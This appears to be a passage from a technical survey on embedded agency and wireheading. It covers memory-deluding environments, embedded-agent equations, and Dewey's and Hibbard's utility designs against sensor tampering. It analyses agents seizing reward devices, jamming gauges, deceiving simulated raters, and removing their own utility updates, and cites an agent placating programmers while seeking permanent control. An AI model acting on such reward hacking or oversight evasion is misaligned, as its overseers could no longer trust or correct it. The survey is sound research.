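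A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, so Orseau and Ring next considered counterfeits with the right number of entries. These are much harder to make. The environment has to fill in the actions the agent would have taken in a past that never happened, and a computable environment can't in general simulate an uncomputable agent. It can do so only once the agent settles into a predictable routine. Whether that happens depends on the agent, and here Orseau and Ring gave arguments rather than proofs:

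- The prediction seeker makes only a limited number of errors, so in a simple world its behavior eventually becomes computable. Some environment has the agent's early actions stored as a finite list and can compute the rest. It can then switch the memory back and forth forever between a past of nothing but zeros and a past of nothing but ones.
- The reward maximizer stops exploring in some environments, and the same trick then works. Adding exploration doesn't remove the problem, because the agent must still spend a growing share of its time collecting reward in ways the environment may be able to predict.
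- The knowledge seeker can be fooled only finitely many times. If a program could predict its actions, there would be two candidate worlds that respond identically to the predicted actions and differently to the others. The agent would never tell them apart, which contradicts its convergence theorem.

The argument about the knowledge seeker has two gaps. Orseau and Ring concede that an environment might turn the real history into a consistent false one by systematically swapping symbols, without predicting anything. The convergence theorem also applies to an agent whose memory is intact. Still, the knowledge seeker, which also resists the delusion box, is the hardest agent to deceive here because the environment can't predict it.

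Encryption wouldn't protect the others. It works at best in environments that let the agent write to its own memory, and many don't.

### Why a coin flip can beat any fixed rule

The third theorem is about agents that choose their actions by a fixed rule. In one environment with two actions, the agent receives the same blank memory and a reward of 0 at steps 1 and 2. The environment records the action taken at step 2 separately from the agent's memory. From step 3 on, whenever the agent repeats the recorded action, it receives the blank memory and a reward of 0 again. If it takes the other action, it receives a different memory and a reward of 1.

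A deterministic agent does the same thing whenever its memory is the same. At step 3 it has the blank memory it had at step 2, so it repeats its action, gets the blank memory back and repeats the action again. Its average reward is 0 forever. An agent that flips a coin differs from the note half of the time and averages 1/2. (With more actions a uniformly random agent does better still, averaging 9/10 with ten of them. The printed proof gives the average as one divided by the number of actions, which is right only for two.)

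AIXI with an intact memory would see that the first action kept failing and try the other. So the familiar result that a deterministic agent can be optimal depends on the agent being able to remember. Orseau and Ring compare the theorem to game theory, where a player may need to randomize to avoid being predictable.

An agent that randomizes its actions, though, can no longer check its past by recomputing those actions. Orseau and Ring left open how such an agent could verify its memory.

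### Acting without knowing the past

An agent that knows its memory may be false doesn't know how many steps have passed. It needs to estimate which environments would have produced the memory it now has, and this leads to a regress. To choose an action, the agent must predict what its later self will do. That later self will have to reconstruct how it got there, which depends on what the agent chooses now.

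Orseau and Ring cut the regress by treating all sequences of past actions as equally likely. The probability of a memory $m$ is then

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\, f_q(m,t)$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $\gamma_t$ is a weight for step $t$, $\Gamma$ is the sum of those weights, and $f_q(m,t)$ is the share of possible action sequences after which $q$ writes $m$ at step $t$.

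Suppose the agent's memory is a string of ten ones. One candidate environment always writes ten ones, so its inner sum is 1. Another records the agent's own binary actions so far. It produces this memory only at step 10, and only after one of the 1,024 possible action sequences, so its inner sum is at most 1/1,024. If the two environments started with equal weight, the agent should now favor the first by at least 1,024 to 1.

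The step weights are necessary because equal weights over infinitely many steps would have no finite sum, but there is no deeper reason for them to favor early steps. Orseau and Ring suspected that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

The utility function in this model scores the memory state that the environment writes. A goal seeker could therefore get full utility from a false memory of reaching its goal. Control over its memory can be interpreted as a delusion box that falsifies its record of the past. Orseau and Ring themselves were concerned that tampering with memory might be an especially effective way for others to change an agent's behavior.

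### From an outside agent to an embedded one

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) looks for an equation whose solution could actually run on a computer, and begins with two older definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg scored a policy $\pi$ by its expected total reward $V_\nu(\pi)$ in every computable environment $\nu$, giving simple environments more weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu(\pi)$$

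Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. AIXI gets the highest score, but a machine that followed AIXI's formula would compute forever and never act.

Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* accounts for hardware limits by comparing programs for a given machine. Each program runs for a fixed time per step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and the machine takes a default action if the program has no answer ready. The best program is the one with the highest average utility over the possible environments. At the water valve, a program that takes five steps to find the perfect setting might score 1 on every fifth step and 0 on the others, averaging 0.2. A crude program that scores 0.8 at every step is better.

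Both definitions keep the agent outside its environment. Orseau and Ring brought it inside in two stages. The first stage, the *space-embedded* agent, resembles the mortal agent of their delusion-box paper, whose code the environment could replace, but its memory is now in the environment too. An external executor still runs the code. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write its memory directly.

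A reward learner also can no longer do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 to that agent's code and 1 to any other.

A *space-time-embedded* agent loses the executor as well, and the environment runs its code. Orseau and Ring picture a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes that tape like any other. The definition no longer needs a time limit, because the agent gets however much computation its world provides:

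$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- $\pi_1$ is the initial content of a block of memory. It can be at most $\tilde l$ bits long, which is as much as the programmers are willing to write. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long.
- $\pi_t$ is the content at step $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is the content at all earlier steps, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the whole sequence up to and including step $t$. After the first step, the content can outgrow $\tilde l$.
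- $\rho$ gives the probability of the next content given the earlier ones. It represents what the designers believe about the world.
- $u$ assigns the sequence so far a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, which plays the part of the horizon function. The weights add up to 1.

The earlier value formulas maximize over actions at every step, whereas this one maximizes only once, over the initial program, and then averages over what the world might do with that program's bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that set the initial program, such as the programmers, make a genuine choice, and the programmers are part of the environment too.

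### An agent with a heart

Their example is set in a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by the same local rule. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern that Orseau and Ring call its "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come in from outside and destroy the heart.

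Suppose the designers are choosing between two initial squares and value survival equally at each of ten steps. With a passive design, the heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step and survives for 5.9 of the ten steps on average. A design that detects and deflects most gliders cuts the risk to 1% and survives for 9.5 steps, so it is the better choice. If the square is large enough, the best design may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently.

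Unlike the survival agent, which must keep its original code, this agent can change everything except its heart. The heart may move away from the cells where it started. Once the agent and the rest of the grid have interacted, there may no longer be a clear boundary between them.

### What becomes of wireheading

Orseau and Ring point out that after the first step, $\pi_t$ can be interpreted as whatever part of the world the utility function examines, possibly all of it. They also note that the best program need not contain the utility function in any form. A designer applies it to the world's history from outside.

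The implications for wireheading described here are an interpretation of the equation, not a claim in the paper. Whether the best program tampers with a signal depends on what the window covers. If the window covers only the valve controller's memory, and $u$ returns the number in a reward register there, the best program sets the register to 1 and guards it. If the window covers the pipe, and $u$ returns the amount of water flowing, jamming the gauge might give the program false beliefs about the water but would not raise its score.

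The designer still has to write $u$, which means stating which patterns in a world of unknown physics count as flowing water. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that a reward signal can't replace that description, even under human supervision. If programmers penalized an agent's attempts to take over its reward, a sufficiently capable agent might keep them happy while it looked for a way to take permanent control.

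### What the dualist framework leaves out

Orseau told MIRI that an agent in the traditional, dualistic framework can still predict that an anvil falling on its body would destroy its sensors and cut it off from reward. He considered the framework fairly safe to use as long as the agent's brain is unbreakable and nothing can affect it, including drugs, heat and magnetic fields.

A dualist model cannot represent a reward that depends on how much computing the agent does to choose its action, because it assumes that only the action itself affects the environment. Soares's *Heating Up game* has such a reward. The agent faces a box of ten prizes and can either take one or do a long computation that cracks the box and gets all ten, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The same limitation would put AIXI at a disadvantage in a trade with a partner who insists on reading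 a commitment in its code, because AIXI's formula selects its outputs but not its code.

Even Hutter's resource-limited version of AIXI gives its own existence a probability of zero, as Soares points out. It considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps per turn, but it needs more than $t$ steps to go through them all, so a world that contains it must run for longer than any world it considers.

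Demski and Garrabrant (2019) generalized the criticism in *Embedded Agency*. In the traditional picture, an agent can model its environment in every detail and never needs to reason about itself, but a real agent has neither advantage.

### Is the embedded framework too general?

Orseau told MIRI that a common objection to the space-time-embedded equation is that it applies to any block of bits, and so loses the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He answered that the framework does allow for objects such as stones, but so does the real world. An artificial intelligence that copies itself and spreads over many machines would be hard to identify as a single system with one input and one output.

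The other objection was that the framework is too difficult to use. Orseau replied that he and Ring had wanted a model closer to reality, not one that made theorems easy to prove, and that anyone who found it difficult should "blame the real world".

That reply does not answer the stronger form of the objection. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Soares objects that the equation requires a distribution $\rho$ that already describes our beliefs about the world, so it does little to explain how an embedded agent should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring had themselves written that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$.

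*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) also places the agent in a world like the Game of Life, but adds the assumption that the world's rule is local, so each cell depends only on its neighbors. With this assumption, the paper proves that if the agent's input cells are the only outside cells that can affect its internal state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent acting on a partly observed environment. Dualism is then a condition that can hold or fail, and it fails when a glider strikes the agent anywhere except its inputs.

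They also proved that every such agent, whatever its size, has a finite capacity and so can't produce some sequences of behavior. Their agents seek *interactivity*, a measure of how much the past helps predict complex future behavior. An agent with this objective does worse if it stops learning.

### Can an embedded agent trust its successor?

Orseau and Ring acknowledged that an embedded agent's calculations about itself are self-referential. Their definition avoids the issue by computing the value of each candidate program and selecting the best, whether or not that program reasons about itself. This specifies the best program, but it doesn't provide a method for an agent that has to choose its own next version.

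The proof-checking agents of Fallenstein and Soares face that choice in a variant of the framework. An untrusted component suggests alternatives to a default plan, each with a proof that it is at least as good. To approve a successor built the same way, the agent must also trust the successor's proofs. If both use the same proof system, that system would have to prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

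An agent that assumes as an axiom that whatever its successors prove is true runs into the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose its goal is for somebody to press a button at some time. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent using standard mathematics can't justify waiting, so it presses the button now, but it also can't justify obviously safe changes to itself.

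Fallenstein and Soares discussed two partial remedies but regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. In the first, an agent uses a hierarchy of proof systems, each of which can prove the one below it sound, but an agent that starts at the seventh level can rewrite itself only seven times. The second allows an agent to justify rewriting itself indefinitely. It uses an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that the next is sound for a restricted class of statements. This class includes claims such as "up to step $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world" for every $\ell$.

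### What happens if AIXI predicts its own actions?

Despite these criticisms, *From AGI to ASI* still describes AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Much recent work therefore tries to embed AIXI itself in its environment. The simplest way is to have it predict the whole history, including its own actions, with a single universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter found that researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail, and they analyzed the resulting agent, *joint AIXI*.

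Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely. In one, the reservoir is full, the next reward is 1 whatever the agent does, and the agent pulls left with 90% probability. In the other, the reservoir is empty, the next reward is 0, and the agent pulls left with 10% probability. Ordinary AIXI values both levers at 0.5. Joint AIXI values left at 0.9 and right at 0.1, because pulling left is evidence that the reservoir is full. Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*.

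Wyeth and Hutter's results concern what the agent learns. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its prior, so the prior may contain no hypothesis that fits them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

- In an environment that simply repeats the agent's last binary action back to it, some sequence of actions keeps joint AIXI from ever settling on the right prediction. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct echoes tends to 0, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.
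- If the designer rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI does learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Its probability for the correct next observation and reward tends to 1.

Wyeth and Hutter thought the second result was unlikely to extend to environments with chance, but the question is open. The failure in the first result may never occur in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions itself.

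Another approach adds a *reflective oracle* to the programs in the prior. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. If a program queries the oracle about its own next output and then outputs the opposite, the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random. An agent with such an oracle can include worlds containing agents like itself among its hypotheses, so its own actions no longer need adversarial treatment.

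At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can make guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result from binary symbols to larger alphabets. The agent still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter could not say how it would treat improvements to itself.

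Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, used a similar construction for agents that predict one another. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include itself. They proved that a universal prior over such universes always links the agent's policy to its environment. Roughly, if the policy and the environment each take 1,000 bits to describe but share 900 bits of machinery, the universe containing both takes about 1,100 bits. The prior then makes the pair about $2^{900}$ times as likely as if the two were independent. An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy can therefore cooperate, because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

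Orseau and Ring started from the possibility that the agent or its environment might modify the agent's policy, which Meulemans and colleagues explicitly left out. Their agents and joint AIXI still receive reward as part of what they perceive, and neither model removes a reward maximizer's incentive to take over that signal.

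## Can a utility function be written so that false observations do not satisfy it?

An agent that maximizes a reward signal has a reason to take over the signal, whether or not the agent is part of its world. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey replaces the sum of rewards as the agent's goal with a utility function of its whole history, and argues that an agent with a suitable function would gain nothing by fooling its sensors. A year later, Hibbard proposed a way to construct such a function.

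### Dewey's case against reward

Dewey was concerned with physical machines, which follow their design only as long as nothing in the world alters them. He argued that a reward-learning machine's final goal is always the reward it observes. The machine may learn that some things are useful for getting reward, but it does not start without a goal and learn one from its environment. It serves human goals only when that is the best way to get reward, so its designers have to block every other way.

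Blocking other ways of getting reward becomes harder as the machine becomes more capable. Suppose a valve controller gets a reward of 0.8 per step for pumping water, but could instead try to seize the device that issues rewards. If it succeeds, it gets 1 per step; if it fails, the operator switches it off and it gets nothing more. Over a long run, it will try once its chance of success is above 80%. A controller with a 50% chance keeps pumping, but after an upgrade that raises the chance to 90%, it tries to seize the device. Dewey concluded that reinforcement learning is not appropriate for a powerful real-world system, and that "no amount of careful design" would change this.

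Dewey also found the usual comparison with drugs imperfect. Pleasure satiates people and makes them less active, but an agent that had seized its reward would keep acquiring energy, space and freedom from interference so that nobody could stop it.

### From a sum of rewards to a function of the history

Dewey wrote the reward maximizer's choice at step $k$ as follows, where $h$ ranges over complete histories up to the last step $m$, and $h_{<k}$ is the history so far:

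$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a)$$

An observation-utility maximizer makes this choice instead:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} U(h)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a)$$

$P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a)$ is the probability of the whole history $h$ if the agent now takes action $a$. In both formulas the agent uses $P$ to predict its own later actions, whereas AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best action. Dewey made this change because the world may interfere with a real machine's later decisions.

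The two formulas differ only in that $U(h)$ replaces the sum of rewards. The sum depends only on the rewards in the history, while $U$ can depend on every action and observation.

Calling $U(h)$ a reward that arrives at the last step would turn the second formula back into the first, but $U(h)$ is not a reward in Dewey's sense. Dewey's rewards are part of what the agent observes, so the agent can raise them by changing the world. The observation-utility maximizer calculates $U(h)$ for each possible future with its current function, so it gains nothing by planning to install one that is easier to satisfy, for the reasons already given about agents that can change their goals.

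### Why tampering with a sensor does not pay

Changing the sensors is a harder case, because the history contains whatever they report. Dewey's answer was that a properly designed $U$ doesn't take the reports at face value. It uses the whole history to work out how likely each real outcome is, and then averages the utilities of those outcomes. In symbols, with $s$ for an outcome and $V(s)$ for its utility,

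$$U(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, V(s)$$

If the agent tampers with a sensor, the history contains evidence of the tampering. The later readings then provide little information about the world, so the utility function doesn't give the history a high score.

The valve controller can serve as a test. Let $V$ be 1 if water flows and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the pump fails 20% of the time when the controller opens the valve.

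| Plan | Gauge shows | $U$, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve, leave the gauge alone | 1 in 80% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.8 |
| Keep the valve shut, jam the gauge at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open the valve, jam the gauge at 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Jamming the gauge gains nothing, because the history includes the jamming. This holds in general. Averaging $U$ over all the histories that could follow an action gives

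$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, V(s) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, V(s)$$

The right-hand side contains no observations. A plan can therefore raise the agent's expected utility only by making good outcomes more likely.

But jamming the gauge doesn't lower expected utility here either, since the plans in the first and third rows tie. It does so only when the agent can act on what it sees. Suppose the controller also has a backup pump that never fails but delivers half as much water, worth 0.5. With a working gauge, the controller switches pumps when it sees a 0 and gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average. With a jammed gauge, the best it can do is stay with the main pump and get 0.8, so it now has a reason to keep the gauge working.

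The equation holds only if the probabilities used in $U$ to assess evidence are the same ones the agent uses to predict the future. Suppose a designer who hasn't thought of jamming instead writes a fixed rule into $U$ that treats a reading of 1 as a 99% chance of water and a reading of 0 as no chance. The agent can predict that a jammed gauge will show 1, so jamming it with the valve shut is worth 0.99, while opening the valve is worth about 0.79.

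Dewey's argument therefore depends on $U$ being "properly designed". Dewey required $U$ to allow for the reliability of the sensors, to infer distant events from local observations, and to distinguish any two outcomes that people value differently. The paper doesn't explain how to write such a function.

### What the class of agents leaves out

Being an observation-utility maximizer does not by itself rule out any behavior. A reward maximizer, for example, is one whose $U$ is the sum of rewards. In a longer draft, which Tim Tyler recommended to a newsgroup in April 2011 (Tyler (2011), in the thread *Learning What to Value*), Dewey made the more general point that every agent maximizes some $U$. One such $U$, which Everitt and colleagues later used for policies, is 1 when the agent acts as its own policy dictates and 0 otherwise. So even a controller that jams its gauge at every step is an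 observation-utility maximizer.

Ring and Orseau's goal seeker is a less artificial example. Its history records every program it sends to the delusion box, but its utility depends only on its observations, so the evidence of tampering does not affect it.

We can compare three possible utility functions for the hilltop agent, which can walk up in 13 steps or use the box to fake its three camera frames in 3. Each step still halves the value of success. In this example, the agent can also spend 2 steps fetching a photograph of the view and 3 more holding it in front of the camera.

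| Plan | Utility from the frames alone | Frames count only if the box left them unaltered | Utility from being on the hilltop, as inferred from the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk up | 1/8192 | 1/8192 | 1/8192 |
| Fake the frames with the box | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold up a photograph | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 |

A rule against using the box still lets the agent use the photograph. Only the last column contains Dewey's kind of utility function, which requires the agent to work out where its camera is.

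*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a utility function over AIXI's whole history still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is going on outside it. This is true, but the last column shows that a function of the history can track the outside world much more closely than a function of the latest observations.

### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard started by observing that people often value things they can't see. His dogs were in another room when he was writing, and he cared whether they were happy. He could neither see nor hear them, so he used his mental model of the house to judge that they were happy. A film on television didn't change that judgment, because he knew that films are make-believe.

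He therefore defined utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program that best explains its history:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

AIXI keeps every deterministic program that fits the history, but Hibbard's agent keeps a single program, which may be probabilistic. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that lists the three observations gives it a probability of 1, but each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. The list is therefore the better explanation only if it is at most 2 bits longer than the probabilistic program.

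In the second step, the agent calculates utility from the program's internal states. If $z$ is a possible history of those states, then

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Hibbard's utility function has the same form as Dewey's average over outcomes, with the states of a learned program as the outcomes. It is still a function of the history, so Hibbard's agent is an observation-utility maximizer. Hibbard added a method for obtaining the outcomes and their probabilities.

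Hibbard acknowledged that the method requires the designer to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. The designer therefore writes a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent has to find something in its model that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. The agent spends a training period learning about its environment before it switches to its real utility function.

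Hibbard distinguished worlds that designers know completely, such as chess, from the physical world, which they know partly, and from worlds they know nothing about. He conceded that a model-based utility function is impossible in the last case. He doubted that any other approach would do much better there, because a designer who knows that a reward signal accurately indicates what the agent should do already knows a lot about the environment.

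### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard supported the proposal with two small examples. In the first, every variable is either true or false.

| Variable | What it is | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | part of the environment | true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true; this result flips 1% of the time |
| $r$ | part of the environment | copies the previous $s$ |
| $v$ | part of the environment | copies the previous $r$ |
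| $o$ | observation | shows $s$, or $c$ if the box is on |
| $p$ | observation | shows $v$, or $d$ if the box is on |
| $a$ | action | the agent's guess at $r$ |
| $b$ | action | turns the delusion box on |
| $c$, $d$ | actions | the fake values that the box displays |

The agent scores 1 when $a$ matches the one environment variable that neither observation displays, and 0 otherwise. The utility function identifies the variable only by this description, so the agent has to find out which variable it is.

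During training, the agent sees $o$ and $p$ go through a seven-step cycle, with occasional disruptions. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce a cycle of seven on their own. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually resumes as if it had been running all along, so something other than $o$ and $p$ must be storing its position. Hibbard wrote a program that tried all 1,458 sets of rules of the shortest possible form and found that only the true rules reproduce the cycle. The agent's model thus has three environment variables, exactly one of which the agent never sees, so the specification picks out $r$.

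To score well, the agent has to know $r$. With the box off, it always does, because $r$ is a copy of the $s$ it saw one step earlier. (Hibbard later put the accuracy at 99%, but by his own equations it is 100%.) With the box on, it has to calculate where the cycle should be, and any flip it doesn't see can make that calculation wrong. Its next guess is right 96% of the time after 7 steps with the box on, 72% after 70 steps, and 51% after 350 steps, which is barely better than chance. Using the box for even one step lowers the accuracy of the next guess by 1%. Since the fake values of $o$ and $p$ bring no utility, the agent leaves the box off.

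Hibbard proved that the agent declines the box if it has learned the right model. He argued that it will learn this model, and later tightened the argument in his book, where he noted a small chance that it won't. The random flips might happen to coincide with something else, such as the agent's own actions, and the agent would then build the coincidence into its model.

### Predicting a visible variable

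The agent had nothing to gain from the box in the first example because the utility depended on a variable that it never observed. The second example is a better test because the utility depends on a variable that the agent does observe. The environment draws a new random value for $s$ every fourth step and keeps it until the next draw. The observation $o$ shows $s$, or a value the agent chooses if the box is on. The agent gets a utility of 1 when its action at the previous step equals "the environment variable that is observed".

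The specification matches $s$, though it could easily have matched the observation $o$. The agent can tell the two apart by experiment. If it fakes $o$ for a step or two and then turns the box off, $o$ returns to its old value, so a separate variable must have stored that value. The table shows how this affects the agent's average utility.

| Utility depends on | Box always off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
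| $s$, the variable in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| $o$, the observation | 0.875 | 1 |

Hibbard gave the figures in the first row. The second row follows from his equations, since an agent that chooses what $o$ will show can always make it equal to its last action. (The 0.875 counts three correct predictions in four and a coin toss on the fourth. If the agent has to act before it observes, as Hibbard's framework has it, it must guess on two steps in four, and the figure is 0.75.)

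This example also shows a limit of the argument. Because $s$ changes only every fourth step, and the agent knows when, it needs to look only once in four steps. It loses nothing by turning on the box for the other three. Hibbard acknowledged the general point that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer benefits from observing, but replied that our universe is fundamentally stochastic.

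Chance alone isn't enough, because the unpredictable events must also matter to the utility and the agent must be able to respond to them. The valve controller with no backup pump had nothing useful to learn from its gauge, even though the pump's failure was random. But an agent that stops looking because it already knows the answer does no harm, since it still guesses $s$ correctly and false observations don't raise its score.

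Hibbard said his paper's main limitation was that it relied on examples and did not prove a result for any broad class of agents. The equation for Dewey's average provides a partial proof. An agent that infers outcomes with the same probabilities it uses for prediction gains nothing from false observations, whatever the world is like. Whether it also has a reason to avoid them depends on the case.

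### Hibbard's revisions

Hibbard's first examples used specifications that were easy to match, but he thought people could not write down their values accurately. His *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) therefore proposed a two-stage agent. The first stage only learns. It observes people interacting with many simpler artificial agents, each of which talks to one person, and reports the most probable model of the world. Hibbard proved that this stage would report accurately and do nothing else, because its score depends only on a history that is already over.

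He also proved that a finite search can find the most probable model. A program that lists the observations always fits the history. If that program takes $n$ bits, no program longer than $n$ bits can be more probable, so the agent needs to check only the shorter ones. The search would still take far too long in practice.

The second stage acts. The designers give it a list of people, and it asks the simulated versions of those people in its model to briefly explore a simulated future by sight and sound and rate it between 0 and 1. The utility is an average of the ratings, weighted so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. The raters are the people as they were when the first stage finished, so the agent gains nothing by changing what they want.

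This avoids having to describe what is valuable, but it brings back the problem of false observations, because the simulated people judge a future by how it looks and sounds. If the valve controller's plans produce a running tap and an almost empty reservoir, a person who inspects only the kitchen will rate that future highly. Although the agent no longer gains by deceiving itself, it may gain by choosing futures that deceive the simulated people.

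In his book, Hibbard made the dependence on the model explicit by giving the utility function two arguments:

$$u_{proc}(h_m, h) = proc(q_m)(h)$$

Here $h_m$ is the history from which the agent learned its model $q_m$, $h$ is the history it is scoring, and *proc* is the designers' procedure for turning a model into a utility function. Every model is an approximation, so every utility function based on one is too, and the agent should update both as it learns more.

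But an update can conflict with the function it replaces. Suppose the controller's early model treats vibration in the pipe as the sign of flowing water, and a better model would show that a loose bracket causes most of it. The current function values vibration, so the update looks like a loss, and the agent has a reason to remove the updating mechanism. Hibbard called this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The two-stage design reduces the problem by letting the designers choose how long the agent learns before it acts. Hibbard later favored a more general solution in which the agent models itself.

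### Finding the water in the model

Hibbard's specifications worked because his environments had three variables and only one fitted the description. If two variables had been unobserved, the agent could not have told which one the designer meant. A model of the real world would have far more variables, and designers might recognize few of them.

*The Pointers Problem*, a later post by an alignment researcher, calls this difficulty the main conceptual barrier to alignment. Its subtitle gives the reason, "Human Values Are A Function Of Humans' Latent Variables". A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, as Hibbard's agent used $r$. People value things like health and friendship, which are latent variables in their models of the world. A machine's model might predict the same observations without containing anything that corresponds to health or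 friendship.

Matching the wrong variable is worse than matching none. Suppose the designers specify "the variable that was 1 whenever we told you that the pipe was full". During training, the pipe was full exactly when the gauge's memory register held a 1, so both variables fit the description. If the agent picks the register, it will jam the gauge, which requires an accurate model of the gauge.

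*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes the same point about agents that learn their goal from observations. If people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

Hibbard responded to worries about inaccurate models by arguing that such models would cause simpler failures before they caused wireheading. In a 2013 note, he imagined mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair if the model is wrong, but in the gauge example the agent's model is right, and the mistake is in the link between the model and what the designers meant.

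### Tampering that leaves no trace

Dewey's sensor argument requires the agent's history to contain evidence of tampering. If the agent does the tampering, its own action is that evidence, but tampering by other people might leave none.

Suppose that before the controller starts work, someone replaces the gauge's signal with a recording that always shows 1. Two programs fit all the controller's observations. In the first, which is 100 bits long, water flows. In the second, which is 103 bits long, the signal is a recording and the pipe is dry. AIXI's prior makes the first program eight times as likely as the second, so an agent that averages over both programs gives the dry pipe a probability of 1/9. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable program, so it gives the dry pipe a probability of 0.

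The difference matters if the agent can inspect the pipe. Suppose inspecting lowers utility by 0.05, and finding and fixing a fault raises it by 1. The averaging agent expects to gain 1/9 (about 0.11) from finding a fault, which is more than 0.05, so it inspects. Hibbard's agent expects to gain nothing, so it doesn't. Hibbard chose a single best model because an agent can compute it, but that choice makes the agent easier to deceive.

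If no inspection could distinguish a world where the goal is met from one where it only appears to be, no utility function could keep the agent from mistaking one for the other. The agent would not have sought out that mistake, however. Dewey and Hibbard's arguments concern whether an agent has a reason to deceive itself, not whether other people can deceive it.

Dewey argued that an observation-utility maximizer would not change its memories to fool its later self, because it evaluates the future with its current utility function. This argument holds if the utility function is applied to the true history, but it fails in Orseau and Ring's 2012 model, where utility depends on whatever memory the environment writes.

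### Was the problem solved?

Some writers soon adopted the idea as an assumption about future systems. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside agents that maximize expected reward, which may wirehead, and instead considers an agent whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs", citing Dewey and Hibbard.

Yampolskiy was less satisfied in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, which surveys the proposed remedies. These include hiding the reward function from the agent, resetting it after every change, and having other machines watch for wireheading. He counted Dewey's and Hibbard's ideas as separate remedies. He wrote of Hibbard's proposal to bind utility to the real world that it is "not obvious as to how this can be achieved".

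Yampolskiy's only examples of wireheading in actual machines come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for improving itself. Eurisko rated its rules partly by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers, which earned it a very high rating. Lenat then put the rating code out of Eurisko's reach. Yampolskiy expected this protection to work for early systems but fail against a superintelligent one, which would probably find a way in.

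One argument for the consensus that advanced machines would choose not to wirehead uses Omohundro's example of a chess machine that keeps a counter of its wins. If its model represents winning correctly, the machine can predict that raising the counter wins no games. The argument depends on that condition, as Dewey's depends on "properly designed".

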